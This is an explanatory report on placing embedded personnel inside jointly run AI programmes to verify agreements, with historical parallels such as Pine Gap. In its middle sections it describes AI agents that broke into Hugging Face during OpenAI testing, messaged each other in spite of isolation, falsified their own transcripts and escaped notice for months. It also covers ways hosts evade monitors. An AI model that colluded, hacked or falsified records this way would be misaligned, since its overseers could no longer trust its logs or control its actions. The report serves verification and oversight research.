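# Embedded Personnel as a Monitoring Mechanism in Jointly Run AI Programmes

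## What embedded monitoring is and what it would check in an AI programme

In embedded monitoring, one party to an agreement places its own people inside the other's organisation, for weeks or years, to see what happens there and check whether the other party keeps the agreement. Bank supervisors keep examiners inside large banks, nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power stations, and allied armed forces lend each other officers. Governments and companies that build or operate artificial intelligence (AI) together could use the same arrangement to check some of what they tell each other.

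A jointly run programme is a project in which two or more states, or a state and a company, share the work, the facilities or the results. Defence ministries have long had such projects. American officials call theirs international armaments cooperation, which DSCU's *Systems Acquisition and International Armaments Cooperation* (2024), a US government textbook chapter, describes as ranging from joint weapons research to exchanges of engineers and scientists. An embedded person is someone whom one party, the sending party, places inside another party's organisation for weeks or longer. The host is the party on whose premises or systems that person works. In a programme with sites in two countries, each partner is likely to be both host and sending party.

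### Four kinds of embedded person

A liaison officer openly represents the sending party and passes information, but does none of the host's work. A secondee is an employee on loan who does the host's work under the host's direction. A resident inspector only checks compliance. Someone in a line post has a job in the chain that directs or carries out the work, as Australians do at Pine Gap, the satellite intelligence site their government runs with the United States.

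These roles can overlap. "Secondee" refers to whose orders a person follows and "line post" to where in the work the person sits, so a secondee may well hold a line post. Ministries do formally separate some of the roles. For example, a 2005 US Department of Defense directive set out separate schemes for foreign liaison officers, exchange personnel and the staff of cooperative programmes. The table shows the roles in their basic form, and an actual agreement could change any entry.

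| Role | What the person does | What the person sees | What the person may report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liaison officer | Speaks for the sending party and carries questions and answers | Meetings, briefings and papers that the host chooses to share | Everything learned, openly, since that is the job |
| Secondee | The host's ordinary work, under the host's managers | The files, tools and colleagues of one team, in detail | Little, unless the terms of the loan allow it |
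| Resident inspector | Checks compliance and nothing else | The places, records and instruments that the agreement lists | Findings on the agreed questions, through a fixed channel |
| Holder of a line post | Directs or carries out part of the programme | Live work as it happens: schedules, orders, running systems | Whatever the agreement allows, with duties to the programme and to the sending party that may conflict |

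Compartments and managed access limit what any of them can see. A compartment is a part of the work open only to named people, and someone outside it may not know that it exists. Managed access is a set of rules that let an inspector check one fact while the host shields unrelated secrets. For example, the inspector might count the processors in a hall with all the screens off. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company to assess its models and safety practices. They resemble resident inspectors with what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls "employee-like access".

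Other ways of checking put a partner's staff on site for less time, or not at all. An inspector on a short visit sees the site only on days the host could prepare for. Analysts using remote sensing, mostly from satellites, can find a data centre and estimate how much power it draws, but they can hardly tell what its computers are calculating. Monitoring built into chips would show a partner how much computing took place, but not why. In defence, short visits are far more common than embedded assignments. According to DTSA's *Foreign National Visits and Assignments Program*, a page from the Pentagon office that writes the rules, US defence sites and their cleared contractors host thousands of official foreign visitors a year, hundreds of them on assignment.

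Proposals for verifying AI treaties also include roles for people, though they mostly cover them briefly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out three mechanisms that work through people: interviews with staff, whistleblowers, and intelligence gathering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes holding the interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of privacy and safety. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes closest to describing a resident inspector. Under its continuous monitoring, inspectors would be at a facility at all times to catch, for instance, tampering with the hardware. An embedded person with real work to do could also overhear things that no interviewer thought to ask about.

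### What a partner would want to check

Agreements about AI tend to start as broad aims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn such aims into concrete claims that somebody can check. For a jointly run programme, there are five obvious claims to check.

Embedded staff would check the size and purpose of training runs. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and a training run is the computation, often months long, that adjusts them using data. Engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A partner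 who can count the chips and knows the dates can therefore put an upper limit on the size of the run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes inspectors matching chip identifiers against the declared inventory and reading the records of large training runs. Purpose is harder to check, because the calculation is the same whether the model forecasts the weather or picks targets.

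A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating that work. Custody of the weights means knowing who holds copies, on which machines, and who may use or move them. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals, which its inspectors examine on site to detect whether anyone has moved or used nuclear material without declaring it. Weights are harder to monitor this way because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

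Embedded staff would also check the agreed safety tests, which probe a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for a tendency to act against instructions. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Partners need to know that a test took place, that the host then uses the same model that was tested, and that both sides receive the full results. If the results are bad, someone also has to check whether the host does what the agreement requires.

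Limits on military use are hard to define precisely. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gave a fuller wording, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". An inspector would need to know which actions count as major. An officer who approves each target after a two-second glance is involved in a sense, but only someone in the room is likely to learn how brief the review is.

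Fifth, embedded staff could check whether results are shared equally. These may include research papers, weights, practical know-how and rights to sell what the programme produces. A host could hand over every model on the agreed list and keep a better one secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the abilities of a secret model used only by its developer are harder to monitor than those of a publicly released model.

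A partner can count chips without embedding staff in the programme. It is harder to check from outside what a run is for, how a finished model is used, or whether a hidden model exists, because permitted and forbidden activities involve the same buildings, machines and skills. Governments faced the same difficulty with atomic energy.

### The argument of 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants answered that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

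The consultants began with the plan that most people had in mind at the time, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and an international body would inspect their atomic plants. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security. Part of the reason was that much of the work needed to build a power reactor is also needed to build a bomb. An inspector at a lawful plant therefore has to judge what its owner intends, which requires understanding the operation as well as the operator does. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a body that only polices would soon "not know enough" to recognise new dangers. The plants that separated bomb-grade uranium in 1946 were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this, so inspectors who looked only for huge plants would miss a small one.

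The consultants gave more weight to the human problems of inspection. Good scientists would not want to be inspectors, because the job offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". A single diffusion plant, one type of factory for separating uranium, would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Their presence would constantly call the host's good faith into question. Suspicion between nations is itself a reason to start secret work, and the consultants saw the rivalry behind it as the plan's fatal defect.

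Barnard and colleagues proposed that the monitor do the work itself. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, run the reactors and separation plants that could yield bomb material, and do its own research, even on explosives. Any mine in someone else's hands would then be a breach, and nobody would have to establish what the ore was for. The Authority's staff would also know the field by working in it. Barnard and colleagues imagined them visiting national laboratories "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors", and expected that engineers giving technical help at a power plant would find out more than any direct inspection could. The Authority could also choose methods that made control easier, for example by leaving an ore deposit alone if it would be difficult to audit. They still called inspection a vital component of any system, and looked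 for ways to make it small enough to be practical.

The point about knowledge holds up well for AI. Methods change within months, and an inspector who has never managed a large training run may not notice that a host has split one into several smaller ones. The point about ownership holds only if the partners agree to do all training above some size in the joint facility, which makes a large run anywhere else a breach in itself. Without that term, a sending party with people in line posts understands the work better but still has to argue about intentions. No government ever handed its plants to an Atomic Development Authority, so the remedy is carefully reasoned but untested.

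The opposite worry is that people who do the work stop judging it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the Authority a "dual purpose", to promote the beneficial use of atomic energy and to maintain security, and the consultants thought it a strength that the same staff would do both. But an engineer who has spent two years on a model wants to see it finished. If a safety test goes badly, one of the engineer's own decisions may be the cause, and the delay affects friends on the team. A monitor's drift towards the interests or outlook of the people being monitored is usually called capture, and it can happen without bribery. The consultants wanted the Authority to answer to the United Nations and to individual nations, which gives some protection against an agency becoming too powerful, but less against engineers becoming attached to the reactor they work on. A partner could send both a line-post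 holder who understands the work and a resident inspector who has no share in it, but this would mean a larger foreign presence, which is part of what the consultants disliked about inspection.

### A company, an ally or a rival

When a state and a company run a programme together, the company tends to have the technical knowledge, but the state can legally compel a company on its territory to admit examiners, which it cannot do to another government. The company may also place its own staff in the government, as under OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Department of War.

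Allies already have staff exchange schemes and often share secrets. They are likely to quarrel over unequal treatment, when one finds that the other has kept the best results or put the interesting work in a closed compartment. Secondees and holders of line posts suit this setting because an ally can ask for a share of the daily work without accusing anyone.

The consultants of 1946 wrote with rivals in mind. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" because his country was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Governments that think this way will not lend each other engineers. A resident inspector with a narrow task and managed access is about the most one could expect, alongside methods that require less trust. Shih and colleagues discuss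 oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, and embedded personnel would presumably count as oversight-based.

### Whether such a programme exists

As of early December 2026, governments are not publicly known to be running any programme in which they build frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day) together and keep monitors inside each other's part of the work, though a secret one is conceivable. There are many proposals for joint development, but they are vague about embedded monitors. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts under that name and no consistent view of its form or purpose. *Capability club*, a proposal from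 the think tank ECFR, would have middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the EU pool the costs of frontier development. The 22 leaders who called for safety tests also asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification. Their statement creates no agency, and Hindustan Times did not find the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories.

Some real projects partly resemble a jointly run AI programme. CERN and the French company Mistral plan to build a model for particle physics, with no timeline or budget yet, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The model would be a specialist tool for reading collision data, much narrower than a general frontier model.

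The European Future AI Initiative is closer. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the planned resources at more than a billion euros. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to some 11,400 processors running continuously. A non-profit laboratory, due to start in 2027 according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, will hire its own researchers and choose its own projects. Because the researchers would work for the laboratory, no member state would be sending people to watch another, and the reported plans include no embedded monitors. The founders have also not yet settled the licences for results, models or weights,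 so partners have no sharing rule to check.

France is also setting up an International Center for AI in Defence in Rennes, where allied staff would work side by side. Defence24's *France leads NATO's AI race, leaving Poland behind* (2026) reported that the center is due to open with at least 34 specialists, 17 of them French, and that it will write standards and assess the reliability of AI systems but will not develop combat algorithms. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden have announced that they intend to join. The five countries still have to write the founding documents, according to UA.News' *Four countries intend to join AI center for defense*. Presumably they have not yet decided what the foreign staff may see in Rennes or whom at home they may tell.

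## What a person on the inside can detect

The decisions of the partners in Rennes will limit what their foreign staff can detect. For monitoring to succeed, an embedded person has to be present where something happens, recognise it as a breach of the agreement, record it in a form that others can check, report it to someone with authority, and get a response. All five steps are necessary. If each independently works 80% of the time, all five will work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

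### How each step can fail

The main benefit of embedding is having someone on site. But one person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a training run continues through nights and holidays, and a host can hold a meeting it doesn't want the foreign colleague to see while that colleague is on leave.

Even people with full access can fail to recognise a problem. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Three outside researchers later studied the records and found that agents OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another had been exchanging large numbers of messages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to the web version of their findings, which Redwood Research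 published, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems on 4 July, a week before the attack. OpenAI's staff opened a security investigation, paused some tests, worked on the vulnerability and approved a restart on 7 July, but agents were messaging each other again by the next day.

OpenAI's staff controlled the computers and the logs, and they saw a sign of the problem. They seem to have treated it as a security flaw, which it was, without realising what the agents were doing together. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through systems for two months without anyone noticing. A foreign engineer embedded with the staff would probably have missed it too.

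The repair also destroyed evidence. OpenAI replaced the affected system with a fresh copy, which it says erased the messages that agents had left there. Evidence can be lost this way without anyone intending it. If the host had denied that the messages existed, a monitor who had noticed them but not copied them could have disputed this only from memory, and hosts rarely let foreign staff take copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting the monitor take a cryptographic hash of a file, a short code that would be different if the file were altered. The hash reveals nothing about the file's contents, but the monitor can use it later to check whether the host is showing the same file.

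Reporting is easier for embedded personnel, who can go home or visit an embassy, than for host staff who want to confide in them. Encrypted messaging offers little protection to someone whose employer has put a camera over the desk or tampered with the computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes a building near the host's offices that the monitoring side secures. The host would regularly send many of its employees there, and all visits would be the same length so that nobody could tell who had talked.

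Finally, whoever receives a report has reason to hesitate, because many alarms are false. Suppose a host breaks the agreement in one year out of 20, and the embedded person raises the alarm in half of those years but also in a tenth of the years when the host keeps it. Then only about one alarm in five is genuine. If a government ended the programme at every alarm, it would usually be punishing an honest partner, but waiting for more proof gives a guilty partner time to hide the evidence.

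### What can be seen from where

Planning meetings are the best place to learn what a training run is for, because somebody has to argue for the budget, set the deadline and name the customer, and people generally do this aloud. A host with something to hide can hold the real discussion earlier among fewer people, then rehearse the meeting that the embedded person attends. If a huge budget is approved within five minutes, that is a hint that the decision was made beforehand.

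A cluster is a large group of linked chips, and its schedule shows which jobs run on which chips and when. Someone who can read the schedule can add up the declared jobs to see whether enough chip time remains for a secret one, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. A hall of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 6.5 million, the remainder would run the whole hall for about three days. That is too little for a large training run, but the same gap every month for a year would add up to five weeks of the whole hall's time.

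The host chooses how jobs are labelled in the schedule, so a reader also needs some sense of which labels are plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a big AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

In code review, engineers read each other's changes before adopting them. A secondee who takes part can see which data go into a model, what behaviour the training rewards, and whether someone has switched off a safety filter. A visiting inspector sees only the files that the host brings out. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* points out that software is quick to change and easy to hide. Reading a file also does not prove that the cluster ran it.

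Training logs, the automatic records of a run, help to close that gap. They typically show when the run started, stopped and resumed, how many chips it used, and how the model's errors fell. If a log shows that training continued for three weeks after the agreed safety test, the host tested a different model from the one it now has. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists doctored logs among the ways to evade inspection, so they are worth comparing with a record that the host finds harder to edit, such as the electricity meter's.

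Over lunch, a colleague may mention something that no file contains, such as a friend's move to a project that the friend cannot discuss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more formal and private arrangement, in which one of the host's employees compares its declarations with what she knows about her own work. Representatives of both sides stay in the room, but neither can see her screen, so the sending party learns none of the host's secrets. The host might send impostors who know nothing damaging, so the sending party would check that each employee has the knowledge that the claimed job requires.

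An embedded person learns most when different sources of information don't match. For example, if 30 engineers stop coming to planning meetings and appear nowhere in the cluster schedule but are still on the payroll, they are probably working on something elsewhere.

### What stays hidden

That sort of absence may be all that an embedded person can learn about computing at another site. Someone at the joint facility could count every chip there and still not know what the host is running 100 kilometres away. Several smaller data centres can also share one large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 5,000 chips as an example size for such a centre and warns that monitors may have to cover even relatively small ones. The most likely witnesses to a secret site include builders, guards, chip suppliers and procurement clerks, few of whom work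 near a foreign engineer.

A host could hide forbidden work from embedded staff in the same building by giving it to a closed compartment of a few people whom it has vetted and keeps under watch. Secrecy is harder to maintain among as many people as normally build a large model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors whom developers credited by name: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting something slip in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 94 per cent. For a group of 20, it would be about 18 per cent. These percentages are illustrative and probably too high, because people picked for loyalty are less likely to talk and may well keep silent together.

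AI agents make small groups more practical. As agents take over engineering work, fewer people know what is going on, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that this will weaken every method that depends on staff. Some people, such as managers and maintenance workers, would remain. The paper also suggests the possibility of training AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. The agents produce more records than anyone can read, so evidence of a breach may go unnoticed in files that the embedded person is allowed to open.

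### The inspection game

How good detection needs to be depends on what the host stands to gain. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir have written a survey of the field. In a basic version, the host gains g from a breach that goes undetected and suffers a penalty F if the inspector detects it. A host that keeps the agreement gets zero. The inspector inspects with probability p and, when inspecting, detects a breach with probability d. The host's chance of being found out is therefore pd, and its average return from cheating is

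(1 − pd)g − pdF.

Cheating does not pay if this comes to zero or less, which is the same as

pd ≥ g/(g + F).

With g = 1 and F = 4, the threshold is 0.2. An inspector who would notice the breach half the time (d = 0.5) needs to inspect with a probability of only 0.4.

Constant presence raises p, at best to 1. It also makes the threat of inspection more believable. A government that pays for visits and finds nothing is tempted to cut them, which makes cheating worthwhile again. The government cannot as easily skip an inspection by someone who is already there.

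The value of d depends on what the person can see, understand and prove, so more time on site does not raise it. Suppose the host hides the work well enough that d = 0.1. Even with p = 1, the chance of detection is half the threshold, and the host gains 0.5 on average by cheating (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4). To remove that gain, the sending party would have to negotiate wider access, send someone who knows the work better, or raise the penalty from 4 to 9.

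A long posting can help if each week brings an independent chance of noticing a breach. If that chance is 2 per cent, someone who stays for a year has a 65 per cent chance of noticing it. A longer stay does not help if the work takes place in a compartment that the person cannot enter, because the weekly chance is then zero.

The values of g and F are guesses in any real programme. If a host thought that a secret model was worth 36 instead of 1, with the penalty still at 4, the threshold would rise to 0.9, which no embedded person is likely to reach. The penalty may also be smaller in practice, because the obvious punishment is to end the joint work, which hurts the sending party as well. If the host expects the sending party to let half of all proven breaches go unpunished, the average penalty falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.33.

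### Reading a sample

An embedded person who cannot read everything can read a random sample. Suppose k of the host's records are incriminating and the person reads a share s of all the records. The chance of missing any one incriminating record is 1 − s, and the chance of missing all k is roughly (1 − s)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 50 records are incriminating, someone who reads 1 per cent of all records has about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. To have a 95 per cent chance, the person would have to read about 6 per cent of all records.

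The total number of records is not in the formula, but it determines how much work it takes to check 1 per cent of them. For 10,000 emails, that is 100, or a morning's reading, while for 100 million log entries it is a million.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises an incriminating record on sight. If that happens only half the time, the chance of finding one falls from 39 per cent to 22. It also assumes that the records are scattered. If all 50 are in a single folder and the reader picks one folder in every hundred, the chance is 1 per cent. Finally, the reader has to draw the sample from a complete list, because a host that chooses the records itself can reduce the chance to zero.

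### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face inquiry is a useful test of how much outsiders can cover, although six days on site is too short to count as embedding. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, visited OpenAI for the inquiry. OpenAI planned for two days, then invited them back twice. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth.

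About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators also received around 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them.

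Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, according to the version from Redwood Research. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous", The Indian Express reported. The investigators never caught the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but doubts that future investigators will be able to say the same.

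The investigators' method for checking coverage is worth copying. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the author of each. The result suggested that they had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30 per cent.

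OpenAI then supplied a fuller set. This time the AI agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely author. The investigators concluded that they now had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board. A sample of 100 is small but large enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 90.

From the fuller set, the investigators learned on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 cases. An earlier search for deception had missed this. These cases were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An embedded person who relies on logs in a programme with many AI agents has to consider that the agents, as well as the host, may have altered them.

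The investigators remained short of time to the end. They searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour, but could not use much of what three of the searches found. Another search, for agents that had tried to warn a human, found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. This is discouraging for the idea of AI whistleblowers, though nothing suggests that OpenAI had trained these agents for that role.

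The terms of the inquiry also limited what it could find. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation of the incident. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged a full investigation into causes could take weeks or months. In November OpenAI announced a new round of outside assessments, and Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to.

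An embedded evaluator would have more time than Wijk and colleagues did, but the task would be harder in one respect, because someone watching for breaches from day to day does not know what to search for. The investigators already knew that an attack had taken place, roughly when, and against whom, so they and OpenAI could search for the right words.

### People compared with devices

Three surveys of verification methods compare human sources with technical ones. All three predate the Hugging Face attack and rely on the judgement of researchers and experts rather than trials in a working AI programme.

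| Survey | Inspectors | Interviews | Whistleblowers | Technical methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Expertise exists, but standards are missing | Part of an inspection at a developer | Precedents exist, but reports may be incomplete, biased or false | Chip tracking and reporting need further research |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Can often stand in for immature technology | High feasibility, in under a year | High feasibility, in under a year | Most need years of research |
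| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | A supplement in the search for hidden sites | Simple, but of unclear effectiveness | Ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness | Potentially the most precise, but open to evasion for now |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews ten methods and gives an example of how to evade each one. It therefore proposes combining them. For example, a whistleblower might tell inspectors where to look. Continuous monitoring leaves the host less time to prepare than a visit does, and it has a precedent in START I, a nuclear arms treaty.

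*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about what people can detect. It describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, and inspectors as a fallback where devices are not ready. For instance, if two governments could not trust the hardware that runs a safety test, inspectors could watch the test alongside the developers. It is difficult to give inspectors enough access to confirm they are seeing the right model without letting them steal it.

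*Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the strictest standard, looking for layers of verification that could each be sufficient on their own. It identifies six, of which three use devices and three work through people. It lists inspections for hidden data centres among 15 supplements that are too narrow or too easy to evade to qualify. Interviews and whistleblowers qualify, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the breach, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

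A high feasibility score mostly means that a partner could have people in place soon, which corresponds to a high p in the inspection game. The score is weak evidence about d, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* states this more openly than the other two surveys. None of the three rates secondees or holders of line posts, who would see more of the daily work than an interviewer does but might have less freedom to report it.

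Embedded personnel can also help protect monitoring devices built into chips. To defeat such a device, a host might have to alter the chip's design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about such a change because it requires several approvals and physical tests. An embedded person at the factory might therefore hear of it, but one at the data centre would not notice it, because the chip would seem to work.

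Partners starting a joint programme now would have to rely mainly on people at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip and checks its work, in less than two years. Meanwhile, embedded staff could count the chips, watch over the cameras and keep their own copy of the inventory, so that when the devices arrive, the partners know which chips they have to cover.

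## Line and command posts as a source of visibility

Embedded staff who want to count a host's chips usually have to ask for the inventory, but the engineer who allocates the chips gets it every morning because they need it to do the job.

In any organisation, work has to pass through the people who hold a few particular jobs. They receive tasking, the requests that tell a team what to work on, before the work begins. Approvals need their signature, and fault reports go to them because they arrange the repairs. Colleagues keep them informed because their own work is soon held up otherwise.

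If part of a cluster fails at three in the morning, the duty manager learns by phone which job was affected, how many chips it lost and how urgently the job's owner wants them back. An observer may read the next day only that there was an interruption. The duty manager can also notice when nobody calls. If a thousand chips fail during a supposedly urgent job and nobody complains, the job's real owner is probably someone who reports problems to another contact.

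Someone in a line post is harder to deceive than an observer, who can be misled with a second set of slides. The host would need a second way of doing the work, with its own schedule, approvals and repair crew, and every extra person involved might talk. People with real work to do also understand more of what they see, as the consultants of 1946 argued, but a duty manager has a full day's work and sees only the parts of the programme which that work involves.

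### How Australians got into the operations room

Pine Gap is a station outside Alice Springs in central Australia, set up under an agreement that Australia and the United States signed in December 1966. Its staff control American satellites that intercept radio signals, and they process what the satellites collect. Since late 1999 the site has also relayed warnings of missile launches. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, manages the site. Because the satellites are American, the Australians who work there are in practice embedded in an American programme, even though the station is on Australian soil.

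Australia's negotiators asked the CIA for access to all the intelligence Pine Gap produced, and got it. But a government that receives every report still can't tell what else the satellites did, or who requested it. In the early years the Americans also restricted Australians who worked in the Operations Room, where staff run the collection around the clock. By the end of the 1970s Australians were working in all of its sections, according to *Australia’s participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2016).

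The senior posts came later. Bob Hawke's government established the post of Australian Deputy Chief of Facility in 1988, and Australians have since served as Deputy Chief of Operations and Chief of Intelligence Operations. On the operations floor, some Australians are mission directors and team leaders, who manage the shifts that collect and analyse signals. Ball and colleagues report that every team of interest has an Australian member, and conclude that the completeness of Australian access is no longer in question.

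That conclusion carries some weight because the three writers who reached it criticise much of what the station does. One of them, Richard Tanter, once led the Australian board of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The three also note that Australian officials think Pine Gap is more genuinely joint than Menwith Hill, its companion station in England, though the officials have an obvious interest in believing this.

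Ball and colleagues found one exception, the US National Cryptographic Room, which Australians may not enter. Australia has its own cryptographic room, presumably also closed to Americans. Such rooms handle a government's coded messages to and from home. The American room must be a tiny part of a site whose operations buildings cover more than 20,000 square metres, but if an instruction from Washington arrives there, Australians learn of it only when an American brings it out of the room or acts on it.

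A nuclear alert in 1973 shows the difference between knowing what a station is for and knowing what it is doing. During that year's Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its major bases, including Pine Gap, on nuclear alert without telling the Australian prime minister, Gough Whitlam. Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026), an article on an investigative news site that opposes the base, treats this as proof of how little say Australia has. But the alert came 15 years before Pine Gap had an Australian deputy chief. Someone in that post would probably have noticed an alert within hours, from the changes to shifts and priorities if not from the order itself, and could have telephoned Canberra. Whitlam would then have known about the alert, but he would still have had no say in whether to call it.

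### Half the staff and a fifth of the operations room

Australian ministers often say that half of the people at Pine Gap are Australian. In *Ministerial Statement*, Christopher Pyne, then defence minister, put the split at approximately 50:50 and added that Australians hold key decision-making positions (Pyne, 2019). Richard Marles repeated the claim about the workforce as defence minister in 2023.

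The claim is true of the whole site, but a partner can learn little from it about what Australia can see. Two papers give more detail. *The corporatisation of Pine Gap* (Ball, Robinson and colleagues, 2015) used Defence Department data to divide the staff by employer, and *Management of Operations at Pine Gap* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2015) estimated who worked in operations. The shares in the table are calculated from their figures.

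| Group at Pine Gap, 2015 | Australians | Total | Australian share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on site | About 400 | About 800 | Half |
| Government employees | About 80 | About 240 | A third |
| Operations staff | 50 officials, plus any Australians among 45 contractors | About 255 | 20 to 37 per cent |

The bottom row matters most for monitoring. The share in that row would reach 37 per cent only if every contractor in operations were Australian, which is unlikely. Declassified Australia gives a lower total of 180 operations staff, which would raise the share of Australian officials to 28 per cent, but Americans outnumber Australians on either count. Many of the other Australians work in security, catering or maintenance. In 2008, half of the roughly 100 Australian government employees were police officers who protected the site.

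Fifty people also provide less coverage than one might expect, because the Operations Room never closes. Keeping one seat occupied day and night takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. If all 50 Australian officials work in rotation, about a dozen are there at any moment, among some 60 staff in total. A dozen can be enough, provided that they are spread across the teams. One Australian in each team would see more of what happens than a majority placed away from the operational work, and an Australian mission director would see more than either.

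Contractors complicate the count further. Private companies employed about 70 per cent of the staff in both 2008 and 2015, and nearly all the major ones were American firms or their Australian branches. Some contractors do central work. David Rosenberg, who spent 18 years at Pine Gap for the US National Security Agency (NSA), described Raytheon employees who sit before racks of equipment and alert the rest of Operations to anything new. An Australian in that job may see a signal before any official does. But Ball and colleagues warn that companies are not necessarily the best or most objective interpreters of Australia's interests, and someone whose next contract depends on an American firm is a doubtful source for Canberra.

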